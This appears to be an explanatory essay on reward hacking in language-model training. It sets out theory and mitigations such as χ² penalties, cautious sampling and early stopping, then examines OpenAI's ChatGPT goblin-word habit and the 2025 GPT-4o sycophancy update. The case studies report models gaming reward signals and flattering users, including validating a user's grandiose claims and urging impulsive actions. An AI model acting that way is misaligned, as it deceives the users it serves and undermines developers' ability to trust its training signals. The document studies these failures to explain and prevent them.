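The effect of selection depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1, because the highest-scoring outputs really are exceptional. If the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation turns negative, but possibly only under extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, proxy and goal have an overall correlation above 0.9999, and the decline begins at roughly the top one in four million, which is further than any ordinary test would reach.

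For thick-tailed errors, one suggested rule is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the outputs, where ρ is the overall correlation. That is about half of the outputs at ρ = 0.9 and about 14 percent at ρ = 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious for normally distributed errors, where stricter selection keeps helping.

For log-normal errors, their numerical calculations suggested that the goal's value rises, falls and then rises again to a higher level, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Kwa and colleagues' threshold theorem covers this case and implies that the value eventually returns to its average without selection, so a second rise can't last.

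When the error depends on the goal, true reward can fall below its starting level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal but a slightly thicker tail for worse outputs. Strict enough selection then pushes the average goal below any fixed value. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze a goal that can't fall below zero and a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection drives the goal to zero, and faster when the error's tail is thinner. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the average goal is roughly 0.01 if the error's density falls as x^−3, and 0.0001 if it falls as x^−5. So when the error depends on the goal, tail thickness alone doesn't show how much harm optimization will do.

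### Capping scores and penalizing rare outputs more

The simplest protection against a heavy tail is to cap the score of each output. If scores lie in a range of width B, the average can't rise by more than B × √(KL/2). Capping the power-law score at 10 leaves a range of 9, so 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 0.9 points instead of 15. How much harm a cap does depends on whether extreme scores ever reflect real differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were capped. A cap also doesn't correct errors in the scores below it.

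Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with χ² divergence. Their definition of reward hacking requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward only under the reference policy, so the proxy may be very wrong about anything that policy rarely does. They note that only multiples of the true reward satisfied an earlier, stricter definition of an unhackable proxy.

Their lower bound on the true gain follows from a short argument. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy and let r be their correlation. The part of the proxy that true reward doesn't explain, proxy − r × true reward, has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Hence

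proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √((1 − r²) × χ²)

and solving for the true gain gives the bound.

For a policy with a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations and a χ² divergence of 4, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.70 at r = 0.9. At r = 0.5 the bound is −0.46, so true reward may have fallen. The largest possible proxy gain at this divergence is 2 standard deviations, which would guarantee a true gain of only 1.25 at r = 0.9 and 0.54 at r = 0.5.

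The Cauchy–Schwarz step also explains why limiting χ² divergence blocks the heavy-tail construction. A small χ² divergence limits the average of any quantity with finite variance, whereas a small KL divergence limits the average only for light-tailed quantities. In the power-law example with t = 10,000, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats but the χ² divergence is about a million. Any policy that gains 15 points in that example has a χ² divergence of at least 300.

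The protection can rule out all of the available improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a task in which some policy improves both rewards, but the bound isn't positive for any policy. In such a task, a developer who insisted on a guaranteed gain would have to keep the reference policy.

Their experiments give a better idea of how much improvement is usually lost to a penalty. For three simulators, they also trained a policy directly on the true reward, so we can calculate what share of that policy's improvement over the reference policy each penalty preserved. Some penalties compare only the actions the policies take in a given state, while others compare their occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there.

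| Simulator | KL, actions only | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Glucose monitoring | −3% | 81% | 86% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 6% | 11% |

In glucose monitoring, slightly lower insulin doses each look harmless, but together they eventually push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which a penalty on actions alone doesn't capture. Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy made a bigger difference in this setting than switching from KL to χ². In the pandemic simulator, the best penalty was KL divergence on states alone, which still preserved only 21 percent of the improvement.

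For a chat model that gives a single answer, the two kinds of comparison are the same. True reward rose from 16.37 to 16.81 with a KL penalty and to 16.94 with a χ² penalty, but fell to 9.16 without a penalty. The difference between the penalties is small compared with the variation between seeds, which was 0.27 for the KL penalty. We don't know how much improvement the penalties prevented, because Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could also hack the larger reward model that served as the true reward.

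All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer couldn't identify without access to true reward. The occupancy penalties also rely on a classifier to estimate the divergence. When Tien and colleagues tried a classifier penalty on their robots, behaviour got worse, but they kept the classifier fixed, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining theirs as the policy changed.

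### Sampling with more caution than best-of-n

In a related method, the developer samples outputs from the reference policy and scores them, without changing the policy's weights. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how close this method can get to a better target policy. The answer depends on *coverage*, measured by the average, over outputs sampled from the target policy, of each output's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. This average, C, is one more than the χ² divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound.

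Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that every method has cases in which it falls short of the target's true reward by at least ¼ × √C × ε, no matter how much computation it uses. With C = 100 and ε = 0.04, the shortfall is at least 0.1 points.

Best-of-n sampling often does worse because increasing n has conflicting effects. It makes the samples more likely to include a good output, but it can also raise the average error to √n × ε, since best-of-n can make any output up to n times as probable. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case loss shrinks only like ε^(2/3), rather than like ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 could cause a loss of 0.01 points instead of 0.001.

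Their alternative multiplies each output's probability by

max(0, (score − λ) / b)

where b sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a χ² penalty. In practice, the developer draws a batch of samples to estimate λ, then goes through samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.

The multiplier grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. The useless answer in the earlier example had a score of 20 and a reference probability of one in a million, and exponential tilting with β = 1 returned it more than 99 percent of the time. With b = 1, the linear rule raises its probability to only about 21 times the reference probability, or about one in 48,000. True reward rises by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with the full standard deviation that exponential tilting would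 have gained if the useless answer had not existed.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the policy and up to 8,192 samples per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the original policy.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
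| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Cautious sampling helped most with the smallest reward model and did little or no harm with the two largest. Best-of-n did slightly better in four of the twelve combinations of three tasks and four reward models, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison favours cautious sampling, because Huang and colleagues tuned b but kept n at 8,192. On the other hand, the tasks have only right and wrong answers, where their theory implies that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

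### Stopping while every plausible true reward still rises

The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, viewed as directions in the space of state and action frequencies. A step in that space raises the proxy most per unit of distance when it points in the proxy's direction. A step is guaranteed to raise the true reward only if its angle to the proxy is less than 90° − θ. The rule is therefore to stop training when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum.

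Optimization can continue until the gain per unit of distance drops to 44 percent of its maximum if θ is 26 degrees, but only to 87 percent if θ is 60 degrees. The same percentages appear in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, which is positive only while proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ². With r = cos θ (0.9 and 0.5 for these angles), the factor √(1 − r²) is sin θ, and √χ² takes the place of distance. The two rules differ in practice because a move into rarely visited states counts as a long distance under χ² but not under Karwowski and colleagues' measure.

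Continuing past the stopping point would almost always lower only one of the true rewards within the angle and raise most of the others. This explains why the rule gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward in tests. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. Calculating the exact path is infeasible even in such small environments, so the tests used an approximation.

A developer also has to know θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from expensive measurements of true reward, such as expert judgments. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

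## Creature words and flattery in deployed chat models

Early stopping and χ² penalties require an estimate of how closely the proxy follows the true reward. The developer of a commercial chatbot has no such estimate. It trains one model on many reward signals at once, and may learn of an exploit only when people complain. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases in ChatGPT, one in which the model kept mentioning goblins and another in which it flattered its users.

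### From a few goblins to many

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the creature words to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI doesn't give either word's earlier frequency. Use of a very rare word can nearly triple without most users noticing, and OpenAI did not find the rise especially alarming at the time.

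The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, a few months later. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene* relays a Wall Street Journal report that one product manager counted more than 20 unprompted mentions of goblins. The model had called a flaw in his code a "classic little goblin".

OpenAI found that most mentions of "goblin" were in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension through language. OpenAI reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". On average, the word appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in a response without that personality.

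The prompt asks for whimsy, which explains some of the difference, but it doesn't easily explain the growth from one model to the next. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, an article about the post, cites an OpenAI chart of the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881 percent under Nerdy, 737 percent under Quirky, 265 percent under Friendly and 64 percent under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. An unchanged prompt could not produce a fortyfold rise by itself, so OpenAI suspected its training.

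### Comparing outputs with and without the word

To find the reward responsible, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs the model had generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, doing so in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

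The 76.2 percent is a share of datasets, not answers. Oks (2026), in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, writes that the word raised the score in 76 percent of "cases", which is easy to misread as answers. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the advantage. Sixteen of 21 datasets would yield 76.2 percent, and a reward that neither favored nor penalized goblins would reach that count by chance only about 1.3 percent of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance. But OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out from the others, so a result based on only 21 datasets would be weaker evidence than the 1.3 percent suggests.

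Comparing outputs from the same task controls for subject matter. Goblins naturally come up in answers about fantasy games, and a reward for playfulness might favour all answers about games. If Codex had pooled every task, the word "goblin" would have seemed to raise the reward even if it made no difference within any single task.

The comparison doesn't hold the rest of the answer constant. An answer that calls a bug a goblin is probably more playful in other sentences too, and the reward may have responded to those. This matters for the repair but not for predicting drift, since by the covariance rule a feature spreads if outputs with it score higher, whatever the reason. Filtering out the word solves the problem if the reward responds to the word itself, but if it responds to a whimsical style, training can raise the score through some other mark of whimsy. The blogger andreea, in *How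 an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, expects that substitution.

A developer could separate the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with a plain noun and scoring both versions of the answer, much as Zhang and colleagues used pairs that differed only in bold text. OpenAI reports no such test. It found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A reward for a style explains this range of comic creatures better than a reward for one word does.

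Oks's more general explanation is that reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole answer, so it makes every part of a high-scoring answer more probable, including the incidental parts. He compares this to how early maize farmers learned to soak the grain in an alkaline solution, which prevented a deadly disease, but also copied useless customs such as blowing on the maize before cooking it. But coarse feedback alone doesn't produce a lasting habit, because over many thousands of answers, training pushes a word unrelated to the score down about as often as up. The goblin habit also required the consistent scoring advantage that the audit found.

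### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Exponential tilting treats each prompt separately, so the reward should not have changed answers given without that prompt. But a real network uses the same weights for every answer, so an update that makes mentions of goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others.

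To check for this, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1 to 4 percent, the share of other answers mentioning them might have risen from 0.02 to 0.08 percent. Few users would notice the second increase in a single conversation, but answers without the Nerdy prompt made up 97.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses.

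OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training. The parallel curves support this, but another reward active under both conditions could also have raised both rates. OpenAI doesn't report the direct test, which would be to train the model again without the Nerdy reward. The figures in PC Gamer fit this conclusion less well, because a 64 percent rise under the default personality is far from proportional to a fortyfold rise under Nerdy. The figures come from two released models in ordinary use rather than from stages of one training run, so the two results don't have to match, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

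### Training on the model's own outputs

Creature words can also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the answers it is given. If reinforcement learning has made a model mention goblins more often, the reused answers contain more goblins, and fine-tuning on them makes the next model more likely to mention goblins even before any reward is applied.

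Optimizing a fixed reward model from a fixed reference policy moves the policy a certain distance at a given β, and then the policy stops. Reusing outputs as training data creates a loop by moving the starting point. A KL penalty then offers little protection, because it holds the new policy close to a reference policy that already has the habit.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a word's frequency depends on the amount of reuse. Suppose a clean model uses the word in 1 of every 10,000 answers, and reinforcement learning triples whatever rate a model starts with. The developer fine-tunes each new model on a mixture of clean answers and answers from the last trained model, and the new model copies the word's frequency in that mixture. The table gives uses per 10,000 answers after reinforcement learning.

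| Share of reused answers | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 3 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 10.5 | 27 | keeps growing until the word is common |

The word's rate settles if the share is below one third, because clean data dilutes the word faster than the reward multiplies it. Above that share, each generation adds more uses of the word than the clean data removes.

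Removing the reward doesn't end the habit immediately either. If the reward were removed after generation 5 in the last row, the rate would fall from 27 to about 14 and then to about 8, because half of the examples would still come from the previous model. A developer who wants the rate to fall faster also has to clean the data.

The evidence that this loop operated in ChatGPT is weaker than the evidence about the reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found "many datapoints" containing the two words. The company doesn't say how many, what share of the data a model had written, or how much of the increase the data caused. The share of model-written data, which andreea also asks for, determines in the calculation whether the habit levels off or keeps growing.

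### The fix and the return in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, shortly after launching GPT-5.4. It also filtered creature words out of the training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell once the personality was gone. We can infer little about the model itself from that drop, because its weights hadn't changed and users had only lost the prompt that produced most of those mentions.

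GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt for the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the full instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

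PC Gamer calls the instruction a "band aid" that leaves the root cause in place. That is fair for GPT-5.5, whose weights still make the words more likely, but OpenAI changed the reward and the data for later training. According to andreea, such instructions are also fragile, for example in long conversations. OpenAI published no mention rates for GPT-5.5 with the instruction, or for any model trained after those changes, so outsiders can't tell how well the instruction or the training changes worked.

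### What OpenAI left out

The largest gap in OpenAI's account is what kind of system produced the Nerdy reward. It may have been a reward model fitted to preference labels, a language model that graded answers against the personality's description, or a simpler style classifier. Several commentators filled the gap themselves. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* blames human reviewers for rewarding the metaphors, and Oks describes a trained reward model and human raters. They rely on a sentence in OpenAI's post that has "we" as its subject and mentions neither raters nor a reward model.

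The bias would affect the policy in the same way whatever its origin. Human raters might have enjoyed the first few goblins. A language-model judge could also have learned to associate goblins with nerdy humour during pretraining, without any human ever preferring a goblin. The case is therefore good evidence that a small scoring advantage can grow into a noticeable habit, but weak evidence about how preference labels create that advantage.

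OpenAI also doesn't return to the complaint that started the investigation, which was that users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar. andreea asks whether compliments or a mentoring tone increased along with the goblins, but OpenAI doesn't report this. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed this exploit only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. Changes in how a model frames ambiguous questions, or in how confident it sounds, would be much harder to find. The essay concludes that rewards probably affect behavior in unintended contexts far more often than anyone notices. That is plausible, but one easily noticed case isn't enough to estimate how many go unnoticed.

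### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Lambert gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The model called this "incredibly powerful" and treated it as a step toward something very big.

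The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

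OpenAI doesn't say how it turned the clicks into a reward. During reinforcement learning the model writes new answers that no user has rated, so some model presumably has to predict the rating. Lambert says the signal came through a reward model. If so, this case is closer to standard RLHF than the goblin case is.

OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but they could still fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.30 points lower than frank ones on average. The thumbs signal raises the relative score of flattering answers by 0.20 points, and a second change raises it by 0.15. With either change alone, flattery remains at a disadvantage (0.10 or 0.15 points), so training makes it rarer. With both, flattery has an advantage of 0.05 points, and even this small advantage is enough for training to make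 it more common.

### Why the checks missed it

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, which used fixed sets of prompts. None of the tests OpenAI required before deployment measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small trial with real users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

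The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI says such tests measure results including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test relied on the same kind of judgment as the reward. If users rate flattery too highly, a policy optimized for their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings. An ensemble has the same weakness when all its members share an error. The testers' impressions came from a different source, so they were more informative than their small number suggested.

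OpenAI's two posts on the update don't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. Behaviour returned to normal after the rollback, so the update caused the change, but this doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. The first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the change to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticized that post as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second, which is much more detailed but more cautious about the cause. In it, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says that each change "may have played a part", and describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. Memory made flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post reports a training run without the thumbs signal or compares the signal's scores for flattering and frank answers.

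Lambert goes further and says that the thumbs signal overpowered the primary rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve. A policy can easily increase agreement but not correct answers to hard questions, so the intuition fits the saturation account from the two-feature reward model, though it remains a guess about GPT-4o.

OpenAI could have tested the thumbs signal directly with the audit it later used for goblins. Someone would first have had to sort outputs into flattering and frank ones, because flattery can't be found with a search term. Shapira and colleagues avoided this sorting by generating both kinds of answer on purpose.

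### A habit that grates and one that pleases

OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The habit became annoying because it was repeated across many answers. A reward that scores each answer separately can't capture that kind of harm, even if it scores every answer correctly. Flattery can also do harm over time, since an encouraging reply that pleases a user today may reinforce a bad decision over several weeks. OpenAI admits that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

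User feedback affects the two habits in opposite ways. People who are tired of goblins complain about them, so a reward based on their ratings would eventually discourage the word. But collecting more ratings would reward flattery more reliably, because it would give a more precise estimate of what users enjoy in the moment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable. In ChatGPT, those evaluators included the users the answers were supposed to help.

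OpenAI could filter creature words out of its data with little loss, because few answers need them. It can't do the same with warmth or agreement, because users are often right and sometimes need support. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Sycophancy tests have a clear standard when a user makes a factual claim, but not when a user is deciding whether to quit a job. OpenAI also proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that still relies on the user's own judgment, and some people may stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.
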